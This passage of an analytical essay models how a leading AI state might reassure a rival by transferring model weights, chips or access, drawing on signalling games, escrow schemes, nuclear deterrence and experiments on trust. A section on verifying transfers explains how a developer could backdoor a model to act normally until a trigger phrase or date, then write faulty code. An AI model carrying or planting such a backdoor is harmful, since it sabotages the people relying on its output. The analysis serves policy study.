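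Patell and Guest observe that a rival might expect to catch up eventually, or to gain some other strategic advantage, and would then need reassurance only until that happened. If it expected to build its own equivalent within a year, weights that kept it level for most of that year could be enough.

### Removing the power to dominate

If a transfer reduces p1 to zero, the rival is safe from domination whatever the leader wants, so the transfer doesn't have to signal the leader's intentions. A hegemony-seeking leader might still refuse to make it, and the refusal would be evidence about those intentions.

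In the worked case, the rival has no reason to oppose even a known hegemony-seeking leader once p1 is below 0.25. The gift of weights in the table leaves p1 at 0.20, so it would prevent opposition by weakening the leader, whether or not the rival knew the leader's type. Information about the leader's type matters more when the rival loses less by opposing the leader. If it lost 4 instead of 10, it would oppose a known hegemony-seeking leader whenever p1 was above 0.10. The same gift would then reassure the rival only because it showed that the leader was benign.

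A transfer is informative only if it greatly reduces the leader's chance of dominance, but such a transfer may also remove much of the danger that the rival wanted information about. Most of the reassurance may therefore come from the shift in power rather than from the signal. The signal still has some use, since a rival that knows the leader is benign can relax in other areas, for example by spending less on its army.

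Patell and Guest discuss another way to remove the power to dominate, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. The leader would keep its lead but make domination extremely difficult or impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them against other countries. One of their more speculative ideas is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack.

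A rival would find such guarantees very hard to check. It would need to know that the leader's known systems were harmless and that there were no secret ones. Even harmless systems might help invent dangerous weapons or build a successor without the same restrictions. To prevent this, a leader would have to make each AI system pass the restrictions on to the next, but Patell and Guest warn that somebody could use the same technique to lock in bad principles permanently.

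A large transfer avoids some of these problems because the rival can test what it has received on its own machines, rather than having to trust restrictions on systems it can't see. But the leader may have secretly kept a much better system for itself. The rival also needs enough chips, engineers and time to turn the model into real protection before the leader moves ahead again.

### Chips in escrow abroad

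A leader could also put assets in escrow with an independent third party, which could refuse to return them if the leader broke its word. This falls between granting access and giving away weights, because the leader can't take the assets back at will but the rival doesn't get them either. Escrow counts as a transfer in the sense used here only if the third party lets the rival use the assets or gives them to the rival after a betrayal.

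Patell and Guest see three difficulties. First, the leader has to get its assets back eventually, or it has no reason to behave, but if they return on a fixed date, a hegemony-seeking leader can wait until then and attack. Second, nobody knows how much the leader would have to hand over, given how rich powerful AI might make it. Third, a leader strong enough to dominate its rival might also be able to take the assets back by force.

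Chips are a promising solution to the timing problem. The leader could house chips abroad and use them remotely for as long as it liked, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked the rival. The leader would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. Patell and Guest also suggest increasing the amount in escrow as the leader's economy grows.

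In their models, escrow is a reducible cost, so it can separate the types only in the special case where a hegemony-seeking leader would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. Chips may work better than money in escrow because the leader would need them to dominate anyone, so losing them would lower its chance of success as well as its wealth. Suppose the arrangement lowers any leader's payoff by 3 through lost security and convenience. With the other numbers from the worked case, a hegemony-seeking leader would refuse it only if p1 fell to 0.18 or below, so the threat of seizure would have to remove nearly two-thirds of its original 0.5 chance of success.

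That would mean putting a very large share of the leader's computing power abroad, and even this might not be enough. A hegemony-seeking leader could train its models on the foreign chips, copy the weights home and attack with the chips it had left. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. The less computing power it takes to train a leading model, the more easily a leader could train one in secret at home. Escrow would probably constrain a leader more if an attack required running millions of copies at once than if a single well-trained model could do the damage.

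This arrangement appeals to a benign leader because the leader gives up little. It keeps using the chips and loses them only if it breaks its promise or if the host seizes them without good reason. A host might do the latter under pressure from the rival.

### When the rival may be hostile too

An irreversible transfer is more informative partly because it is more dangerous, but benign leaders face that danger too. A benign leader can withdraw access if the rival starts using the model to attack power grids, but it can't withdraw weights. Dennis and colleagues warn that misuse becomes easier, and oversight harder, as more people gain access to powerful systems. If these risks raised s above c, both types of leader would refuse the transfer.

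The objection is serious, but a hostile rival may also raise the cost of opposition. Suppose s is 20 because the rival is dangerous, and c is 25 because its sabotage is unusually damaging. A benign leader would lose 20 by handing over the weights and 25 by refusing, so it would still hand them over. A hegemony-seeking leader would get 0 with the transfer and 5 without it, so it would still refuse. The benign leader would also refuse if s rose above c, and whether that happens depends on the rival.

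A more important problem is that the leader could not take back the weights, while the rival could resume its sabotage the day after receiving them. If the rival wanted dominance for itself, it would have good reason to accept the weights and keep opposing the leader, which would then lose both s and c. The calculation so far has assumed that the rival opposes the leader only out of fear. A leader that doubted this would be right to hesitate, even if it had no wish to dominate anyone.

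A benign leader could hand over capability in stages and stop if the rival misbehaved. However, the early stages would leave most of its lead intact, so a hegemony-seeking leader would probably carry them out too. It could then stop and blame the rival, which might find it hard to prove that it hadn't misbehaved.

Safer kinds of cooperation have a similar weakness. Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety research where rivals could work together without advancing dangerous capabilities or exposing secrets. They judged that shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI might be especially suitable. Such work would have a low s, but it would barely change the leader's chance of dominance, so a hegemony-seeking leader could join in without giving up much. Better verification could still help indirectly by helping the rival check whether the leader was hiding a stronger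 model.

Defensive help might be a better compromise. The leader could use its own model to find flaws in software that the rival's hospitals, power stations and nuclear command systems depend on, and hand over the repairs instead of the model. The rival would keep the repairs, which would be much less useful for attacking others than the weights. But the repairs would lower the leader's chance of dominance only if its plans relied heavily on cyberattacks. The rival would also have to let a foreign power's AI examine its most sensitive systems.

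## What decisive advantage is thought to be worth

If a transfer would lower a hegemony-seeking leader's chance of dominance by more than the rival's opposition would, a leader that badly wants dominance may refuse a transfer that a less ambitious one would make. Otherwise, it may be the most willing of all to make the transfer.

### Two effects of greater ambition

Let D be the chance of dominance that a leader keeps if it refuses and faces opposition, minus the chance it keeps if it makes the transfer:

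D = (1 − q)·p0 − p1.

In the base case, D is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2. Refusing raises a hegemony-seeking leader's expected value from dominance by 0.2 × V, but the leader loses 10 more from opposition than it would have lost from the transfer. It therefore refuses only if V is at least 50. In the earlier example, supervised access left the leader a 0.4 chance of dominance, so D is −0.1. The table shows what a hegemony-seeking leader gets from each choice as V rises.

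| Value of dominance (V) | Refuses and faces opposition | Gives up most of its lead | Grants supervised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −3 | −1 | 14 |
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 38 |
| 300 | 75 | 25 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 285 | 95 | 398 |

A leader that values dominance (V) at 40 would rather give up most of its lead than endure the sabotage, so the rival would mistake it for a benign one. Above 50, the leader refuses, and the more it values dominance, the more it would lose by pretending to be benign. Offering supervised access, by contrast, beats refusing by 17 when V is 40 and by 113 when V is 1,000, so the most ambitious leaders gain the most from it.

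This qualifies Yoder's finding that the greediest states do not bother to reassure anyone. If the rival expected a large, lasting transfer, a very ambitious AI leader would refuse to make it and accept the rival's opposition. But the same leader would be willing to reassure a rival that was content with access the leader could withdraw.

### Benign leaders that want the advantage too

So far, a benign leader has been assumed to place no value on dominance, as in the models of Patell and Guest. But real governments with no wish to conquer anyone might still want a decisive advantage as insurance against a rival that catches up later. Patell and Guest presume that leaders of both types share this worry to some degree.

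A government might also trust itself to use the advantage well, perhaps by preventing wars or stopping others from building dangerous systems. James Fearon, whose signalling game Patell and Guest adapted, however, argues that if AI really conferred godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them (in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The officials who would hold those powers would probably find this argument less persuasive than citizens might.

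Suppose a benign leader values dominance at a fraction f of V. It makes the transfer only if the dominance it gives up, f·V·D, is worth no more to it than the c − s it saves. A hegemony-seeking leader still refuses only if V·D is at least c − s. The types therefore separate when

f·V·D ≤ c − s ≤ V·D.

With f at 0.25 and the other numbers from the base case, the two types separate only if V is between 50 and 200. Below 50 both make the transfer, and above 200 both refuse. If V is 300, a benign leader values dominance at 75, so it gets 7.5 by refusing and 2.5 by making the transfer. The upper limit is always 1/f times the lower one, so the range would be 50 to 500 if f were 0.1 and 50 to 100 if f were 0.5.

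When the stakes are very high, benign leaders may also keep their technology, so a rival learns little from a refusal to share and has to rely on what it believed before. With the earlier numbers, a rival that saw a 30% chance of facing a hegemony-seeking leader would leave the leader alone. A hegemony-seeking leader could then keep its whole lead without pretending to be benign, because benign leaders would refuse too.

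A benign leader can respond to higher stakes by transferring less capability. If V is 300 and f is 0.25, the transfer distinguishes benign leaders from hegemony-seeking ones when it leaves the leader with a chance of dominance between about 0.17 and 0.27. If the leader is ten months ahead and each month of lead adds 0.05 to that chance, it must keep between 3.3 and 5.3 months of its lead. If V is 1,000, it must keep between 5.2 and 5.8 months, a range of about eighteen days. Published estimates of the American lead differ by several months, so no government could set a transfer that precisely.

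The size of f probably depends on how much the leader fears its rival. A benign government that expects the rival to attack it one day will want the insurance badly, and to outsiders it will look much like a government that wants dominance for its own sake. Secure nuclear forces should reduce f, because a state that can already deter an attack is less dependent on an AI advantage to survive. They may also prevent anyone from dominating a nuclear-armed state.

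### Could a lead in AI bring dominance?

The condition depends only on the product of V and D. If a transfer would cut a leader's chance of winning something worth 1,000 from 5% to 1%, that leader has the same payoffs as the base-case leader, who has a 50% chance of winning something worth 100. Someone who thinks decisive advantage is unlikely can still expect transfers to separate the types if the prize is large enough. But if the chance is 5% and the prize is worth only 100, D is 0.02, and hegemony-seeking leaders will fake because V would have to be at least 500 to stop them.

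People who think the chance of a decisive advantage is high usually expect a lead to grow. AI already helps to build better AI, so a country that is slightly ahead might pull further away. Some works go further and claim that the only country with powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence and gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest cite Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as one of these.

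There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely on this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They predict that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

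凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, describes how METR reached this figure. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It found that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an index of many tests, up from about 15. Its main estimate was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, though it removed the supporting evidence from the public version. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

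If a rival kept working at the old pace while the leader worked 1.9 times as fast, in a year the leader would make almost 23 months' worth of progress and the rival 12. A ten-month lead would therefore grow to nearly 21 months. The leader would also recover more quickly from giving its weights away. That would raise p1 and lower D, and a transfer that once separated benign leaders from hegemony-seeking ones might stop doing so.

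But the rival's researchers also use AI, so the gap widens only if the leader's AI speeds up research more than the rival's does. A study of one American company can't show whether that is happening. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time, and think any lead would be too uncertain to tempt its holder into drastic action. They assumed companies would mostly make their breakthroughs in public view. That assumption looks weaker now that American companies are reportedly holding back models much stronger than the ones they sell.

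Even a state with a long lead in AI would have to turn that lead into power over a nuclear-armed rival. In another chapter, Mueller lists what enthusiasts expect AI to provide: attacks that other states cannot withstand, invulnerability to nuclear strikes, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating rivals' political systems. Fearon doubts that any of these would let one nuclear power conquer another.

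To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. For example, if the attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, they would all work only 37% of the time. The rival could also use decoys to make the attack harder. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried about AI finding their submarines at sea could keep them in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

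Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also wrote about this in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025 and later discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They accept that a state whose AI undermined nuclear deterrence could threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries as no other state can (Rodriguez, 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*). They disagree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about how likely AI is to undermine deterrence.

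They think the most plausible method might be a cyberattack on the networks that connect a country's leaders to its weapons, since some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. But as Rodriguez summarises their view, an attacker could not test its malware on the real target, and even a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. If the target had 400 warheads and the strike destroyed 95% of them, twenty would survive. Fearon adds that a cyberattack on communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or overthrow the government.

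Missile defence has a different weakness. It cannot stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Even against a perfect missile defence, a country could smuggle small bombs across the border or send them into ports on underwater drones. Fearon thinks American missile defences have already helped prompt Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

Wealth also gives a country little power over a nuclear-armed state. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and thousands more warheads, but Fearon points out that it cannot safely invade North Korea or make it stop developing nuclear weapons. He admits that a country would have little defence against an AI that could persuade almost everyone of anything, but he considers such an AI fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead.

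Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is less confident that these obstacles will hold. He defines decisive advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage, and argues that AI-assisted research could make this practical. He notes that a successful first strike could begin and end a war between great powers within hours. But the leading power would first have to design the weapons, build them and learn to use them, while its rival adapted its own forces. AI might greatly shorten the design work without shortening production and training as much.

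Fearon's argument that a leader could not take over a nuclear-armed rival seems strong, and it does not depend on when powerful AI arrives. It is weaker when the leader seeks smaller gains. He allows that being first to use AI could help a country seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. A system that crippled a rival's military networks while protecting the leader's own could also give the leader a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a time. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally have much less protection than China or the United States.

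A leader that wanted only these smaller prizes would have a lower V but a better chance of success. Suppose regional supremacy were worth 30 to it, and its chance were 0.8 without a transfer and 0.1 after one. D would be 0.48 − 0.1, or 0.38, and V·D would be 11.4, just above the 10 it would save by sharing, so it would refuse. The types can therefore still separate even if decisive advantage in the strictest sense is impossible, as long as a lead in AI is valuable for something else.

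### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

Mueller argues that peace depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. There is little evidence of those beliefs, and most of it is indirect.

The American government does not seem sure that a short lead in AI would bring lasting dominance. Its July 2025 AI plan endorsed open-weight models, which a rival can download, and the administration has been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China. The government did title the plan *Winning the Race*, and in the same month the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, but it might do both in an ordinary contest for markets and better weapons.

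Chinese beliefs are harder to judge. Mueller suggests Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach powerful AI first, expecting China to copy it and put it to better use. In that case they would want to spy on American laboratories but have little reason to attack them. They might also doubt that the American government could control a system a private company had built. Mueller offers these as possibilities, without evidence that anyone in Beijing holds such views.

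There is some evidence that people in China's military take American AI seriously as a source of state power. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. These researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's. This suggests they would not be reassured to hear that the leading models belong to private firms, though it does not show that they expected the United States to dominate China.

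American forecasts also reach China quickly. 凤凰网 published its report on the AI Futures Project's predictions two days after they came out. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell AI's military potential to a nervous rival. But he recognises that companies influence such beliefs more than the American government does, and companies have reason to make large claims because they want investment.

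### When the leader and its rival disagree

The two governments could easily hold different beliefs about decisive advantage. Suppose a government that believes in it uses the base-case chances, and one that doubts it uses a tenth of them (0.05 without a transfer and 0.01 after one). Let V be 100 for a hegemony-seeking leader and 0 for a benign one. As before, the rival would lose 100 if the leader dominated it and 10 by opposing the leader. Each leader knows whether its rival would oppose a refusal.

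| Leader | Rival | Does the rival oppose a refusal? | Who makes the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes | Believes | Yes | Benign leaders only |
| Doubts | Believes | Yes | Both types |
| Believes | Doubts | No | Nobody |
| Doubts | Doubts | No | Nobody |

The rival is most likely to be misled when it believes in decisive advantage and the leader does not. A hegemony-seeking leader without that belief expects −12 from refusing and −4 from sharing, so it shares. It believes the transfer gives away a little income and almost no chance of dominance. If the rival assumes that the leader believes in decisive advantage too, it will calculate that a hegemony-seeking leader would have got 15 by refusing and only 5 by sharing, and conclude that the leader must be benign.

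This mistake does no harm while the leader still thinks dominance is out of reach. But the leader may change its mind as its models improve, and if it has rebuilt its lead by then, the rival will have relaxed for no good reason. Before relying on a transfer, a rival should ask what the leader thought it was giving up, as well as what the technology is worth.

When the leader believes in decisive advantage and the rival doubts it, the rival sees no reason to oppose the leader, because it would have to give up 10 to prevent an expected loss of 2. Even a benign leader would keep its technology if it understood this. If it wrongly expected opposition, it might give away most of its lead, and the rival would think any leader would have done the same.

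A leader that publicly doubts decisive advantage may calm its rival, as Mueller's advice implies, but it also makes its own transfers less convincing. If American officials spent years telling China that AI could never overturn nuclear deterrence, and China believed they meant it, Chinese analysts would have little reason to see a gift of model weights as a sacrifice. If the officials had instead spent those years boasting that whoever won in AI would rule the world, the gift would be much more convincing, but China might already have decided that it needed to stop the United States.

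## How a rival reads the transfer

No real transfer would separate the two types of leader perfectly. Some hegemony-seeking leaders will share because they misjudge their own prospects, and some benign ones will refuse because their companies object or they fear the rival. So the rival has to judge how much more often benign leaders make such a transfer than hegemony-seeking ones do.

### How far one transfer should move a rival

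Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is benign, and expects benign leaders to make a certain transfer 60% of the time. Of 100 possible leaders, 30 are benign, and 18 of those make the transfer. If hegemony-seeking leaders make it 10% of the time, 7 of the other 70 do too, so 18 of the 25 leaders that make the transfer are benign. A rival that sees the transfer should then raise its estimate from 30% to 72%. But if hegemony-seeking leaders make the transfer 40% of the time, 28 of them do, and the estimate should rise only to about 39%.

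That difference can decide whether the rival stops opposing the leader. For example, the earlier gift of weights leaves a hegemony-seeking leader a 0.2 chance of dominance. The rival would lose 100 if dominated, its opposition works 40% of the time, and here it loses 4 by opposing. Opposing a leader it knows to be hegemony-seeking therefore prevents an expected loss of 8, so the rival keeps opposing if it thinks the leader is at least 50% likely to be hegemony-seeking. It stops if it thinks the leader is 72% likely to be benign, but not if it thinks the likelihood is 39%.

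Hegemony-seeking leaders would not need much cunning to share 40% of the time, because overestimating the risk of being stopped could lead them to share. A leader that put this risk at 0.5 when it was really 0.4 would expect a payoff of 10 from refusing and 12 from handing over the weights.

The rival won't know these rates either. If it thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely, it should use the average, 25%, which brings its belief to about 51%. A second gift would help, but probably less than the first, because a hegemony-seeking leader that had a private reason to share once is likely to have it again.

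A refusal is also evidence that the leader seeks hegemony, though weaker evidence than a suspicious government might think. With the more favourable rates, a refusal lowers the rival's belief that the leader is benign from 30% to 16%, so about one in six leaders who refuse would still be benign.

### What players did in the laboratory

Kydd's model predicts that players who know the odds that a partner is benign will draw roughly the right conclusions from each other's moves. Yoder and Haynes tested this at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. For each game, they paired two people at random and told them the odds, which were one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes, α, took six values from 0.2 to 2. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type for a 50-cent reward and said how sure they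 were.

Cooperation was better evidence of benign intent when the stakes were higher, as the theory predicts. Benign players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If roughly half of all players were benign, a benign player was at most one and a half times as likely as a hostile one to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and more than five times as likely at the highest. These ratios happen to be close to the invented ones above. Players' stated trust also rose more after a higher-stakes signal.

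Benign players seldom dared to send the most convincing signals. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often at middling stakes, again as predicted, but much less often than they should have. The theory predicted that every benign pair would cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Yoder and Haynes found that the rate never got far above 40% when they pooled the three levels of trust. It peaked at 54% when trust was high. When trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time even at middling stakes.

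Pessimism seems to explain part of this. When benign players should have cooperated in the first round, they defected 43.4% of the time. With high trust and α at 0.6, they earned an average of $0.91 if they cooperated first and $0.65 if they defected first. The defectors were also worse at reading other people. After seeing a partner cooperate, their trust rose by 19 percentage points and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 25 points and 79% for benign players who had cooperated themselves.

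Fear of losing money might explain the defections but not the bad guesses. Players also didn't improve with practice over a session. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait that only some people have. If they are right, the same transfer could succeed or fail depending on who leads the rival state.

Reassurance is easier in the game than it would be in an AI transfer, because the players knew the exact prior odds and could see exactly what their partner had given up.

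### People who need reassurance most

Outside the laboratory, people also interpret evidence according to their politics. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals had the largest effect on the views of people who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed Americans further apart.

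The same could happen among a rival's advisers. A trusting adviser might think there is a 60% chance that the leader is benign, while a suspicious one puts it at 10%. If both think benign leaders are six times as likely to make the transfer, the trusting adviser's estimate rises to 90% and the suspicious adviser's to 40%. If the suspicious adviser thinks benign leaders are only one and a half times as likely to make it, that adviser's estimate rises to just 14%. Nobody has data on how often hegemony-seeking AI leaders give away weights, so it would be hard to show that this adviser was reasoning badly and not just being cautious.

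People also seem to require stronger evidence of friendly intent than of hostile intent. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents took mobilising a small part of an army as good evidence of hostility, but did not take withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. If governments react the same way, one cancelled chip shipment could undo the effect of several deliveries.

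Students and voters may be better stand-ins than they seem for the people who decide how China or the United States responds to a transfer. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists overstate how much the two differ. In an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Kertzer and two co-authors found that the legislators varied a lot in how credible they thought a signal was. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained the variation better than their military or political experience did. Yoder and Haynes think policymakers might follow the theory more closely than students do, but they cite a study in which military officers and undergraduates made significantly different choices.

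Governments also decide in groups, which probably doesn't help. A 2025 experiment by Kertzer and colleagues found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and changed their estimate less when they received new information. Earlier experiments found that groups were as prone as individuals to think less of an offer because an opponent made it (reactive devaluation).

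Almost all of this evidence comes from Americans and Israelis, while the most likely recipient of an American transfer is China. One of Kertzer's studies surveyed people in both the United States and China. It found the habits of mind behind the security dilemma in both publics, but especially among the Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other side's perspective often made them favour escalation. This suggests that considering Washington's perspective might not reassure Chinese officials, although a survey of the public is weak evidence about a few senior officials.

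### What the transfer was for

A rival may believe that a leading power gave up something valuable in a transfer and still not know what the transfer was meant to achieve. Yoder calls this kind of problem issue ambiguity. A state wants to know the other side's goals on the few issues the state itself cares about most. But it sees only the other side's actions, which might serve several goals at once, and it doesn't know how much the other side values each goal. Yoder compares this to an equation with two unknowns.

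The main example is China's claims in the South China Sea. China might want the area for its resources, for military power in the region, for control over shipping, or because it matters to national identity. The United States would care a lot about control of shipping and very little about the resources. China therefore has reason to stress the motives that worry Washington least, whatever its real ones are. Nazi Germany did something similar in the 1930s when it described its aggression as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

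A state that makes a friendly gesture wants its rival to think the gesture concerns the issue the rival cares about most. An AI leader might sell chips to make money, make the rival dependent or win goodwill from third countries, but it would gain by describing the sale as restraint.

Such side benefits can prevent the transfer from showing that the leader is benign. A hegemony-seeking leader with accurate estimates would be only 3 better off keeping its weights than handing them over, so it would share them if the deal also brought it income or influence worth 5. The rival can't see this benefit, so it has to guess how many hegemony-seeking leaders would have had one like it.

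The rival's dependence is a worse problem than money, because it can raise the leader's chance of dominance. Yoder argues that economic ties, like arms control agreements, reassure only when they favour the receiver. A rival that relied on American chips and software updates would be in the weaker position. Chinese officials would probably notice that weakness after Washington cut off even its allies from two leading models in June 2026.

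A benign leader can make its purpose clearer by refusing to profit from the transfer. It could give the weights away without asking for anything in return or putting conditions on their use. But this makes the transfer more expensive and harder to defend at home.

Refusals are ambiguous too. A government may withhold its model weights to protect its companies' profits, not to dominate other countries. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over issues in the Western Hemisphere that it cared about far more than Britain did. Yoder points out that once those disputes were settled in America's favour, the two countries turned out to have largely compatible goals on the issues Britain cared about most.

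### Whether the goods are genuine

The rival must also check that it received what the leader promised. Some of this is easy. It can run the weights on standard tests and compare the answers with those the leader's paying customers get. It can also try the training methods on a small model. If the leader left out a crucial step, the results should be disappointing, though the rival might not know whether the leader or its own engineers were at fault.

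Backdoors are harder to find. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase or date, and then to write faulty code or give bad advice. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading the weights, and ordinary testing will miss it unless someone happens to try the right input.

A hegemony-seeking leader would be strongly tempted to send a doctored model. Suppose sending one lowers its payoff by 3 but gives it a 0.4 chance of dominance if the rival is fooled, for an expected payoff of 37. If the rival detects the tampering, it discards the model and opposes the leader, whose payoff is then 12, 3 less than if it had refused the transfer. With these invented numbers, the leader will send the doctored model unless the rival has at least an 88% chance of detecting it, which no existing test can guarantee.

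The rival could protect itself by running the model only on isolated machines and keeping it away from military networks and important software. These precautions are sensible, but they make the transfer less informative. Suppose they meant that sound weights lowered the leader's chance of dominance only to 0.3 instead of 0.2. A hegemony-seeking leader would then get a payoff of 22 by handing over the weights, and would do so gladly because it knew the rival would be too suspicious to make much use of them.

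Even an honest leader might have removed some knowledge from the model, for example by training it to know less about biological weapons because it feared terrorists. The rival could suspect that the leader was keeping the best parts for itself. The leader can reduce this suspicion by listing what it removed and why, but the rival still has to trust that the list is complete.

### News about the size of the lead

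A rival also learns from a transfer how good the leader's technology is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a similar side effect in competition between companies. An AI laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its system can publish the evidence, which helps others defend themselves, or keep quiet. A competitor then decides whether to speed up its own research. Although the warning doesn't include how advanced the laboratory is, the competitor can guess from it, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often.

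In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding have made a major advance, compared with 10% of the others. Speeding up adds 10 to the competitor's payoff if the laboratory has made the advance and nothing if it hasn't. It also subtracts 3, or 6 once the competitor knows that the danger is real. With no news, the competitor would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up. If it sees a verified finding and knows nothing else, it expects to gain 7 and lose 6, so a true warning makes speeding up worthwhile by a margin of 1, even though it doubles the amount subtracted.

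Laboratories in the model expect that publishing a warning may lead a competitor to speed up, and the advanced ones have more to lose if it does. In one version of the example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The competitor therefore discounts the warning somewhat, putting the chance of a major advance at 60% and speeding up after about 61% of warnings.

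Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding finds no public proof that the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress in general. It reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

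States could react in the same way to a gift. Suppose a rival thinks that the leader is only two months ahead, which at 0.05 a month means a 0.1 chance of dominance, and that there is a 70% chance the leader seeks hegemony. The rival would gain 2.8 by opposing the leader and lose 4, so it does nothing. Then the leader hands over weights that are much better than the rival expected. The rival now thinks there is a 72% chance that the leader is benign. But it also infers that the leader was sixteen months ahead and is still eight months ahead after the transfer, which means a 0.4 chance of dominance. Opposing would now gain it about 4.5, more than the 4 it would lose, so it starts to oppose the leader even though it trusts the leader far more than before.

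A benign leader in this position might do better to keep quiet, at least until the rival discovers the truth another way. The danger is smaller if the rival already has a good idea of the lead, or if the transfer removes most of it.

The comparison with Ding's model fails in two ways. Ding finds that laboratories can avoid much of the pursuit by warning defenders through a confidential channel that the competitor can't see. A leader that wants to reassure its rival can't do this, because the rival is the recipient. Ding also notes that if the lead were impossible to overcome, news of it would discourage the competitor from investing. While a company in that position can turn to other products, a government that fears for its survival may resort to sabotage or war, and Patell and Guest warn that this risk may rise even if AI could never cause the feared shift in power.

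### Hedging after a transfer

A rival can reduce what a hegemony-seeking leader gains by pretending to be benign. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder finds that a declining state can do this with limited containment short of war. A hostile rising state then gains less from acting friendly, so friendly acts become better evidence of benign intentions. In the model, this evidence is good enough that the declining state does not go on to start a preventive war, even when the shift in power is large.

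Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, reach a related result in a model where the declining state can choose any response from doing nothing to full-scale war. The option of a limited response prevents war and lets the rising state show its preferences by holding back, contrary to the common view that low-level conflict is simply destabilising. In both models, the state that wants to reassure is the one gaining power, as an AI leader would be.

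The earlier example of chips on the rival's soil shows how this might work. Both types of leader made that transfer, which lowered either type's payoff by 6 and left a hegemony-seeking leader a 0.3 chance of dominance. Now suppose the rival keeps up some opposition even after receiving the chips. As before, a leader that refuses to transfer them gets a payoff of 15 if it seeks hegemony and −15 if it is benign.

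| Hedging after the transfer | Chance that it stops the leader | Cost to the leader | Hegemony-seeking leader gets by sharing | Benign leader gets by sharing | Who makes the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24 | −6 | Both types |
| Light | 0.1 | 2 | 19 | −8 | Both types |
| Moderate | 0.2 | 5 | 13 | −11 | Benign leaders only |
| Heavy | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | −16 | Nobody |

Moderate hedging by the rival makes an otherwise uninformative transfer informative, but it reduces the benign leader's gain from sharing rather than refusing from 9 to 4. If the rival hedges slightly more, the benign leader has no reason to share, and the rival again learns nothing about the leader's goals. Yoder accepts this loss, which takes the form of limited competition between states whose goals are in fact compatible.

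The rival also has to keep hedging after it has been reassured. If only benign leaders shared, a rival that received the chips would know the leader was benign and would want to stop hedging to save the expense. A hegemony-seeking leader that expected this would then share too. Yoder therefore suggests hedging unconditionally, so that a hostile state meets some opposition whatever it does. The rival could do this with commitments that are hard to reverse, such as building its own chip industry. Its remaining doubts would also give it a reason to keep hedging, but a weak one. At 72% confidence, the moderate hedge in the table is worth only about 1.7 to the rival, so it would keep the hedge only if it cost less than that.

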